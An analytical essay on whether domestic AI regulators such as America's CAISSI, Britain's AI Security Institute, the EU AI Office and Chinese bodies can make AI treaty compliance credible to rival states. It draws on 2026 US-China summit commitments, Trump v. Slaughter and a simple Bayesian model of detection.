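# Whether Domestic Independent Regulators Can Make AI Compliance Credible to Rival States

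## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

In agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), as in agreements on weapons, each rival state has to judge whether the other is keeping its promises. One possible source of evidence is a domestic regulator, a body that a state sets up under its own law to inspect, test or report on AI activity within its borders, including the government's own. Such bodies normally answer to a public at home, and it is much less clear that a foreign government with reason to expect cheating would take their findings seriously.

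Suppose two states agree that neither will build an AI model above a certain size without telling the other. One of them runs its largest AI projects through its defence ministry and laboratories it controls. After a year, its AI regulator inspects the data centres and records and announces that it found no violation. Should the other state, which had nobody at the inspection, believe the announcement?

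The regulator may have done its job honestly and well. But the government may also have told it what to write, or shown it only the buildings where nothing was wrong, and other states may not be able to tell which happened. A state that wrongly believes the announcement holds back while its rival pulls ahead, and one that wrongly disbelieves it may leave a working agreement and restart the race that the agreement existed to prevent.

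The problem is milder when a private firm builds the AI. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement is usually also breaking domestic law, so its government often has its own reasons to want it caught. When the government builds or directs the AI, the regulator has to investigate the people who appoint and pay it, probably on matters they classify as military secrets. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes China's AI laboratories as state-directed and finds that elsewhere private companies make the most consequential decisions, in opaque and largely unregulated settings. Governments control military uses of AI in both cases.

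### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build these models from data in computing jobs called training runs. A training run produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable machines. Compute means the chips and processing used to train or run a model. Frontier training runs need a great deal of it. Chatham House cites a projection by the head of OpenAI, a leading American developer, that a single future run could require $100 billion in capital. Spending on that scale is hard to hide completely, but outsiders can detect a data centre much more easily than they can find out what its chips are computing.

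A rival state here means one that would lose if the other party secretly broke the agreement, and that has reason to expect it might. An ally that receives the same regulator's report stands to lose less from a lie and is less likely to expect one.

Compliance is conduct that matches what a state promised. Credibility is the degree to which others have good reason to believe in that compliance. Either can exist without the other, since a state can keep every promise and still convince nobody, or cheat for years while keeping a good reputation.

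Transparency means that outsiders can see relevant information, for example a public register of large data centres. Verification goes further. It means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party is keeping an agreement. Shih, Song and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification lets countries pursue shared safety commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them. Confidence is a matter of degree, and much of the argument over domestic regulators goes wrong when people treat it as all or nothing.

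Verification is external when the rival itself, a third state or an international body carries it out. One kind of external verification uses a state's national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, operated without the inspected state's help. Technical verification relies on instruments, tamper-evident records or cryptographic proofs that are meant to need little trust in the inspected party. A domestic regulator could operate such instruments as well as a foreign inspector could. They are valuable to a rival because the operator would find it hard to falsify the result.

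A regulator issues a clean report when it says it found no violation, and an adverse report when it says its own state, or a firm there, broke the rules. Its formal independence consists of its legal protections, such as fixed terms of office. It has actual independence if it would report a violation that its government wants hidden. A foreign government can read the legal protections in a statute, but it has to infer how officials would behave under pressure.

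A report has to be both correct and complete, so even an honest one can mislead. If a state truthfully describes six data centres but leaves out a seventh, its declaration is correct but incomplete. A regulator that knew only of the six could then issue a clean report in good faith.

### The two positions

Sceptics hold that a rival will treat any domestic regulator as an arm of its government. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

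1. A government that secretly breaks the agreement wants a clean report just as much as a government that keeps it.
2. A government that builds or directs the AI can also influence the body that inspects it, through appointments, money, orders or control over what the inspectors get to see.
3. A rival cannot tell from abroad whether the regulator would resist that influence.
4. So the rival should expect a clean report whether or not the state is cheating, and it learns nothing when one arrives. Only external or technical verification can move it.

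Defenders of domestic regulators accept that a cheating government would want a clean report. They doubt that it could always get one.

1. Some regulators publish findings that damage their own governments.
2. Foreigners can observe a good deal of this, in published adverse reports, court judgments, open records and public quarrels over budgets or dismissals.
3. A government would pay heavily at home to stage such a record for a foreign audience, and would have to keep paying for years.
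4. A rival that sees the record therefore has grounds to think that a violation would probably have led to an adverse report or at least a public row. The absence of both is some evidence of compliance.

The disagreement is about whether a government can control what its regulator reports, and whether a rival state can tell if it does. These questions need separate answers, because a regulator could be fully willing to expose its government and still look the same to every foreign intelligence service as one the government controls. The sceptics would then be wrong about the regulator but right that its reports of compliance persuade nobody. The reverse case is worse for the rival, which trusts a regulator because of its impressive public record and then finds that the record covered only matters the government did not mind losing on.

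I think any version of the defence should give that last possibility some weight. A record of fining companies or embarrassing ministers over civilian matters is only indirect evidence of how the same officials would handle a secret military project. Even courageous officials can't act on a project they never learn about. The defenders' argument therefore depends on the regulator having access as well as independence, and the usual short statement of it leaves access out.

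The sceptics' claim is also ambiguous. It could be a prediction that a rival *will* ignore domestic reports, which the record of past agreements can support or undermine. It could also mean that a rival *should* ignore them as evidence, which depends on how likely a clean report would be if the state were cheating and if it were complying. What governments do can differ from what the evidence warrants, since they might disregard useful evidence out of habit or hostility, or profess for diplomatic reasons to believe a report that their analysts discount.

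### Sufficient, worth something, worth nothing

Much of the argument over these positions mixes up claims of very different strength.

A domestic report is *sufficient* if a rival could rely on it alone, with no inspectors, instruments or intelligence of its own, and go on keeping its side of the agreement. Whether a report is sufficient depends partly on the regulator and partly on the promise. A report that is good enough for a promise to share safety test results may be nowhere near good enough for a promise to forgo a decisive military advantage, because misplaced trust would do much more harm in the second case.

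Calling the report *worth something* means only that it should change the rival's estimate of compliance by some amount. This is a weak claim, since moving from 60 to 62 per cent confident probably wouldn't alter any of the rival's decisions. The report could still matter in combination with other evidence, for instance if it explained a building that satellites had already photographed.

Calling a domestic regulator's clean report *worth nothing* means that the rival should be exactly as confident of the state's compliance after the report as before. This is a strong claim, though people often present it as the cautious view. It is true only if a clean report is just as likely from a cheating state as from a compliant one. If there is even a small chance that a cheating state's regulator would refuse to sign, or that someone on its staff would reveal the cheating, the claim is false, though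 the report may change the rival's confidence only slightly.

A sceptic who shows that no rival would stake its security on a domestic report has shown that the report is insufficient, but it may still be useful. Rivals could learn something from it and still need inspectors, so a defender cannot prove it sufficient just by showing that it is informative. One can consistently believe that only external or technical verification could ever be sufficient and that a good domestic regulator reduces the remaining uncertainty. One can also consistently dismiss every clean report from a certain regulator but take its adverse reports seriously, since governments seldom gain by falsely confessing to a breach.

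### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the rivals for whom these questions matter most, have so far made only a few public commitments on AI, all of them thin. In September 2026 a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), announced that the two governments had held the first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that month, and the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

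The two accounts differ slightly even at this level. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in itself, but it concerns what the leaders agreed on, which anyone judging compliance would need to settle first.

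The summit brought no major breakthroughs, and the one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times reported that President Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By mid-November, the public statements still had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could be valuable in a crisis, but it is a weak source of evidence about compliance because it carries only what the sender chooses to send. Silence could mean either that nothing happened or that somebody decided not to report it.

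Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover shared methods for testing advanced models and the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). What the round produced is unclear. Neither Bessent's later description of the summit nor the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting includes any result from the round.

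Bessent did announce an agreement that humans must stay involved when armed forces use AI. He counted it among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. But he described two different rules in the same interview. At one point the rule covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another it was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI system that picks targets inside an operation that a general has approved would satisfy the narrower rule about major operations but might well break the broader one.

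The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, over a week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

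None of the commitments in these published accounts comes with a means of checking it, such as inspections, a required exchange of records or a task for a regulator in either country. The military promise would also be unusually hard to check from outside. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers a country has, but not whether an officer or a computer program decided to fire one. The evidence would lie in the armed forces' command procedures and software, and the government that made the promise controls every record of whether it kept it.

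External verification faces political obstacles too. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept provisions that would give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home. If that is right, domestic regulators may be attractive simply because the alternatives are unavailable. But Chatham House also says that most regulators lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models themselves and depend on developers' own reports or on voluntary access. Even a fully independent regulator in that position may add little to the developer's word.

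The Chinese refusal may be less firm than Chatham House suggests. Its analysis cites no statement by a Chinese official to support the point, and access to model weights is only one thing a verification agreement might require. On 24 November 2026, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Shih and colleagues, several of them Chinese, published a paper on the possibilities and limits of joint verification.

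## What makes a regulator independent, and what a foreign government can see of it

Governments may yet agree to foreign inspections, but until they do, each has to make do with the oversight bodies the other already has. The usefulness of these bodies depends first on what they are independent of. People usually call a regulator independent if it doesn't take orders from the companies it oversees. This matters to a rival state because a regulator that defers to a developer may overlook a secret training run that the government itself would have wanted to stop. But when the government builds or directs the AI, the rival mostly needs to know whether the regulator could defy ministers.

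A body can easily be independent of industry but not of government, or the reverse. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, did not defer to industry when it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022, but it is also an office of the Chinese Communist Party's central leadership. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, is outside government, but it can see inside an AI company only with that company's permission.

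Legal protections also do not reliably show whether a regulator acts independently. An official with a protected seven-year term may be a loyalist who would never embarrass the president who chose him, while an official with no protection may publish an unwelcome finding and accept the consequences. Conduct under pressure is better evidence, but most regulators go for years without a serious clash with their own government.

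### Six tests for a foreign observer

A foreign ministry that wanted to judge another state's AI regulator could start with six questions.

1. Who appoints its leaders? A head of government who chooses alone can pick someone who won't look very hard. A rule that requires the legislature's consent, or reserves seats for the opposition, gives other people a say. The rule and the appointees' careers are usually public.
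2. Who can dismiss them, and for what reasons? A fixed term protects nobody if the president can end it at will. What happened to the last official who published something unwelcome is better evidence than the wording of the law. EU judges looked closely at dismissal rules when they considered an American privacy review body in 2025.
3. Who pays? A ministry can starve a regulator without dismissing anyone, and a regulator that lives on industry fees has a different problem. The amount matters as well as the source, because testing frontier models takes expensive computers and staff whom the laboratories would also like to hire.
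4. What may the body enter? The law might allow it into company data centres only, or also into defence laboratories and classified projects. It matters too whether it can arrive without permission, and who gives it the list of places to visit.
5. May it publish unasked? A regulator that needs clearance for each report can be honest in private and useless to a foreign reader. If someone can black out passages, the observer should ask who decides, and whether the regulator can object in public.
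6. Do courts protect it? Judges might order a dismissed official back to work, enforce a right of entry or force the release of records. Cases that the government lost and then obeyed are the most informative.

Good answers to some of these questions can't make up for a bad answer to others. Legal protection is little use without access, and a regulator that can go anywhere but publish nothing tells a foreign government no more than an intelligence agency does. Good answers should raise a rival's estimate of the probability of compliance, but by much less if the regulator can't enter facilities or publish its findings.

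Some of the answers are much easier to get than others. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, anyone can read the appointment rules, budgets and court judgments. Whether a regulator has access to classified sites is hard to learn almost everywhere, since the existence of a site may itself be secret. Openness also skews comparisons between countries, because a free press reports a regulator's embarrassments that would otherwise stay hidden. An observer who merely counted scandals would therefore place more trust in regulators that the press cannot report on.

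### The American testing centre

The United States has no AI regulator in the full sense. The closest is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models for safety and capabilities. CAISSI is a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the second half of 2026.

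In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models (relayed on 10 June in Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on the same reporting, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the order. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, but without making its findings public.

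A week before the Journal's story, President Trump had signed an executive order that made part of the same work secret. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised both matters in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported a larger role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible.

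Budd's reasons would not reassure a reader in Beijing. He praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones, and for exposing security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so that businesses could avoid them. Nothing in the letter suggests that these adverse reports were inaccurate, but they were about a rival's products. They are no evidence that the centre would publish something equally damaging about one of its own government's projects.

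The centre also does badly on appointment and dismissal. Its director took the job in April 2026 and lost it within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The head of the parent institute has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

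A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more detailed account from The Information, a technology news site. According to that account, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months before. If so, one of the people who ordered the centre to stop publishing was already helping to run it.

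Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and an informal reporting line has no legal text to check. The evidence that publication ended is stronger, because outsiders can see that the reports have stopped.

The centre is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, by the AP's figures. It had roughly 30 staff in July 2026. It has nonetheless done more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Those agreements are voluntary, and because they are with companies, they would not give an inspector access to a model that a military agency was training for its own use.

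The move towards the White House could help the centre learn more, but it would give a rival reading the centre's clean report even less reason to think that it could have said anything else. People who defend the move told the AP that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and a White House official told The Information that the reason for it was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A neglected office with 30 staff can't inspect much, and a president who wanted it to look inside classified projects could arrange that far more easily than a commerce secretary could.

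Outsiders cannot yet read the rules for the testing either. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the federal records law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce key documents. On the sixth test, the courts have at least given outsiders a way to ask for the documents.

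A foreign observer can see useful evidence in Washington, including a senator from the president's own party objecting in writing, former officials talking to reporters and a nonprofit suing the White House. This evidence shows that pressure on the centre is hard to keep quiet and that the pressure has worked so far.

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

Congress could try to fix this with a statute that gave the centre's leaders fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for misconduct. This was the standard way to make an American agency independent for most of a century, until the Supreme Court largely abolished it on 29 June 2026.

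The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege any of the three legal grounds. Slaughter sued over her removal.

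In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the limit on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the Constitution's text, which vests the executive power in a single president. He argued that the president needs subordinates to execute the laws and, because he answers for what they do, must be able to remove them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection on the theory that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

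Who can have protection therefore depends on what counts as executive power. The Court pointed to the FTC's powers to write rules with the force of law, to investigate businesses and rule on violations itself, and to sue in federal court. More generally, the Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties.

*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that, after the decision, the president can probably remove members of dozens of commissions similar to the FTC without cause. But the Court ruled only on the FTC's commissioners and declined to define the outer limits of executive power. It left open whether its ruling applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited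 an older case that treated investigating and informing as work that might help Congress do its own.

The ruling did not explicitly settle whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints. Those officials may still have little protection. As the National Law Review points out, the president can tell the agency head to remove them, and can dismiss an agency head who refuses.

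On the same day, the Court reached the opposite result for the central bank in *Trump v. Cook*. The president had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court voted five to four to let her stay in her job while she fought the dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that courts can review the president's claim to have cause, that a governor must get notice and a chance to answer before removal, and that the protection against removal without cause is constitutional.

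The majority based the last point on the Federal Reserve's descent from the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept at a distance from political control. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or whether they would justify removing her. Roberts warned that the government's reading would turn the governors' protection into "at-will employment" (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

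Under the sixth test, *Cook* shows a foreign observer that an American court can keep an official in office against the president's wishes. An AI inspectorate would have trouble claiming the same protection, because the founders had no comparable inspection body.

### Access or protection

The two rulings suggest that a US body with the power to enter a laboratory without its consent probably exercises executive power, so the president can fire its leaders at will. A body that only reports may keep its leaders' protection from dismissal, but it will see only what others choose to show it. If this is right, American law makes it hard for a single regulator to pass both the dismissal test and the entry test.

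The first half of the inference is fairly solid for any regulator backed by penalties. An agency that orders a company to open its training records, fines it for refusing and sues to collect the fine is acting against a private party in the ways the U.S. Supreme Court listed. Inspection without the power to punish is a less certain case, because the opinion has passages supporting each side. Roberts counts investigative powers as quintessentially executive in one passage, but in another he leaves room for bodies whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature".

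Congress might try to use that room to create an AI inspectorate modeled on the Government Accountability Office, its own audit body. The Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its functions. The inspectorate would investigate and report to Congress, while other bodies would make rules and impose penalties. It might then have leaders whom the president could not fire and more access than the simple inference suggests.

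If a laboratory refused to admit the inspectorate and the inspectorate sued it directly, it would be exercising one of the powers that made the FTC executive. If it had to ask the Justice Department to sue, the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss, would decide whether the inspectors got in. And if the Defense Department refused them entry, the inspectorate would be asking one part of the executive to act against another. The president would then control the inspectors' access instead of the inspectors themselves, and foreign governments would find that control harder to detect.

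Roberts, writing for the Court, also objected that insulating agencies from the president does not insulate them from politics and tends to increase the influence of Congress. A rival state would then have to judge whether Congress wanted a violation exposed. Sometimes it would, especially if the opposition party controlled one chamber, but members of both parties might keep quiet about a military project they had voted to fund.

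No ruling has yet confirmed the claim that a reporting body "may keep its protection." The closest thing to a test is the case of Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office. President Trump dismissed her in May 2025, a day after her office released an inconvenient draft report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The Court let her keep working while she sued, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it stressed this was not a ruling on the merits.

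Designers of other institutions face a similar trade-off. *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists making decisions purely advisory as one way to save specialised tribunals after *Slaughter*. That might protect the judges, but a losing party would be free to ignore their decisions.

### The June export order and Rasser's proposal

While the centre was losing its right to publish, the government showed how it would act on a safety finding without a regulator to constrain it. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it now needed a licence to provide two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, that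 the company had decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter explained that officials feared users could bypass the model's safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and making biological weapons. Rasser (2026) gives the fullest account of how that fear led to an order, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found the weakness, and Amazon's chief executive took it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The order followed within about a day. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and it remained unclear whether anyone independent had checked the finding.

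The government had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and some people saw the order as retaliation. Without relying on that claim, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, argues that even a sound technical case needed a proper process. An order like this could also hinder foreign inspections, since an inspector from a rival state is a foreign person and would presumably have needed a licence even to query the models.

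Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security of frontier models, with the existing centre as its technical core. It would examine a model for 30 days before release, with much of that time overlapping the developer's own testing. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency could conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the orders, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

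He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it from appropriations rather than industry fees, to keep industry and politicians from controlling it. He also wants unclassified findings, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing outside evaluators and reviews by the Government Accountability Office. He mentions proposals for a budget of $100 million a year, ten times what the centre gets now.

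On paper this would do much better on the six tests, but *Slaughter* removes one of its main safeguards. An agency that could order a company to restrict a model would exercise executive power on almost any reading of the decision, so the president could probably dismiss its leaders before their fixed terms end. Rasser's proposal, published less than four weeks after the ruling, does not mention the decision.

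Much of the rest could survive. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work, and that Congress can still require Senate consent to appointments. Congress could also require a quorum, or the agreement of some minority-party members, before an agency acts. But a president could undermine both requirements by firing the minority members, as President Trump fired both Democrats at the FTC. That could leave nobody to withhold agreement, or too few members to act. If an agency stopped work for that reason, the stoppage would at least be public.

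Of the remaining safeguards, a duty to publish written findings seems the most useful to a foreign reader. A compliant new director could still publish dishonest findings, but would have to sign them and expect dismissed predecessors and competing evaluators to read them. Rasser has allies in mind, who might agree to recognise American reviews and spare their companies from repeating them. The agency he proposes would examine models before their release, so it might not cover a government model that was never sold, which is the case a rival would worry about most.

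### How other bodies compare

Other AI oversight bodies have different mixes of the same strengths and weaknesses, but none has both protected leaders and the right to enter military projects and publish what it finds.

| Body | Who can replace its leaders | What it can enter or demand | What outsiders get to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Commerce Department, under the president | Company models, by agreement | Nothing new since officials stopped publication |
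| AI Security Institute (UK) | The science ministry | Company models, mainly by agreement | Its own research and test results |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Documents and models from companies, with fines for refusal | What the Commission decides to release |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Party and state leaders | Filings and safety assessments from public AI services | Lists of services that have registered |
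| AI Safety and Development Association (China) | Its member institutions and their superiors | No power of inspection | Research and statements |
| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general (California) | The governor for the office, voters for the attorney general | Incident reports and risk summaries from developers | Anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| METR at Anthropic | METR itself | Internal tools and staff, by agreement | METR's reports, with limited redactions |

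British ministers created the AI Security Institute in 2023 without a statute, so its leaders have no more legal protection than CAISI's. It has a much larger budget and publishes its work. A foreign government that trusted it more than CAISI would be judging it by how ministers have treated it so far, and a new British government could treat it differently without Parliament's approval.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers on the list. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that refuse. But the Act excludes AI meant only for military, defence or national security purposes. The office is useful to a rival mainly because American developers that sell in Europe must answer to it, and neither the White House nor the companies can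 dismiss its staff. For Beijing, its findings about an American company would be third-party verification, though only of the company's commercial models.

China's Cyberspace Administration can examine services that companies offer to the public, and companies have good reason to fear it. Its generative AI rules do not cover organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a state laboratory's internal project would fall outside them. Because of its ties to the party leadership, the agency also seems very unlikely to publish an adverse report on a project the leadership had approved. The AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes launched in 2025, is China's counterpart to the British institute in international meetings. Its members include respected scientists whom foreign researchers know personally,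 but they have no right to conduct inspections.

A US president cannot dismiss California's regulators, because they are state officials, and *Slaughter* does not change that. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The attorney general can impose civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so this requirement covers some systems that are never sold.

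Little of this will be visible from abroad. *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will release summaries with the names removed, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains. Developers may also redact their published safety plans to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The national security exception would cover most of what a rival state would want to know about military work.

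People who follow the law closely disagree about how much checking it involves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a scheme in which companies design their own safeguards and public bodies get the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. On the duties described above, the critics have the stronger case, because the office learns mainly what developers tell it, and a developer hiding a breach would leave it out.

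The Carnegie report also illustrates how hard it is to keep experts independent of industry, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and they tend to know each other. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports.

Private evaluators inside the laboratories get closer to the work than any of these public bodies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a report in Ukrainian, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff.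 Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This arrangement meets the fifth test better than the American government's own centre can, because a foreign reader can at least learn that something was removed and what the evaluators thought of the removal.

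OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

By law, a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, and no statute obliges either company to keep them. Anthropic also lists compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish. Checking compliance with an agreement that capped the size of training runs would require that information, so METR might know whether Anthropic had complied and still be unable to show a foreign government the figures.

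## How much a regulator's report should change a rival's belief

Existing AI oversight bodies are partly independent at best, and none can inspect everything a rival would want inspected. A simple probability model helps show how much a report from such a body should change a rival's belief. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real regulator, but the model shows which of a regulator's qualities matter and how they combine.

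### A clean report

Let *v* be the probability that the rival assigns to cheating before it reads the report. Let *q* be the chance that the regulator is actually independent, and *d* the chance that an independent regulator finds a violation if there is one. Suppose that a government-controlled regulator always reports that the state is compliant and, to keep the first calculation simple, that an independent regulator never accuses a compliant state by mistake.

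A compliant state then always gets a clean report. A cheating state gets an adverse report only if its regulator is independent and also finds the violation, which has a probability of *q* times *d*. The chance that it gets a clean report is therefore 1 − *qd*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

belief in cheating after a clean report = v(1 − qd) / [v(1 − qd) + (1 − v)]

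Suppose that *v* is 0.30 and that *q* and *d* are both 0.8. Out of 100 states, 30 cheat. Their regulators expose about 19 of them, and the other 11 or so get clean reports, as do the 70 states that comply. A rival that reads a clean report should therefore lower its estimate of the chance of cheating from 0.30 to about 0.13.

| Regulator | q | d | Belief in cheating after a clean report (0.30 before) |
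|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by the government | 0 | any | 0.30 |
| Doubtful independence, moderate access | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Probably independent, no access to secret projects | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Certainly independent, no access to secret projects | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Probably independent, good access | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

Because *q* and *d* multiply, even certain independence is worth little if the regulator would find only one secret violation in ten.

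The right value of *d* is the chance of finding the violation that a cheating government would choose to commit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a whole verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a cheating government will pick the route where detection is least likely. A regulator that would find nine in ten violations at registered data centres but only one in ten at hidden military sites therefore has a *d* close to 0.1.

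The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has for decades planned its inspections around target detection probabilities. Its safeguards glossary gives the example of checking fresh reactor fuel with a 50 per cent chance of detecting gross defects. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the agency's modelling target for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material at about 90 per cent.

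Inspectors can fall well short of a detection target even at sites they know about. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimated that a state with a large declared reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, could divert roughly enough plutonium for a weapon in about a month without detection, because the plant's normal accounting discrepancies would hide the loss. A *d* of 0.8 is therefore generous for a new AI regulator, which would also have to deal with undeclared sites.

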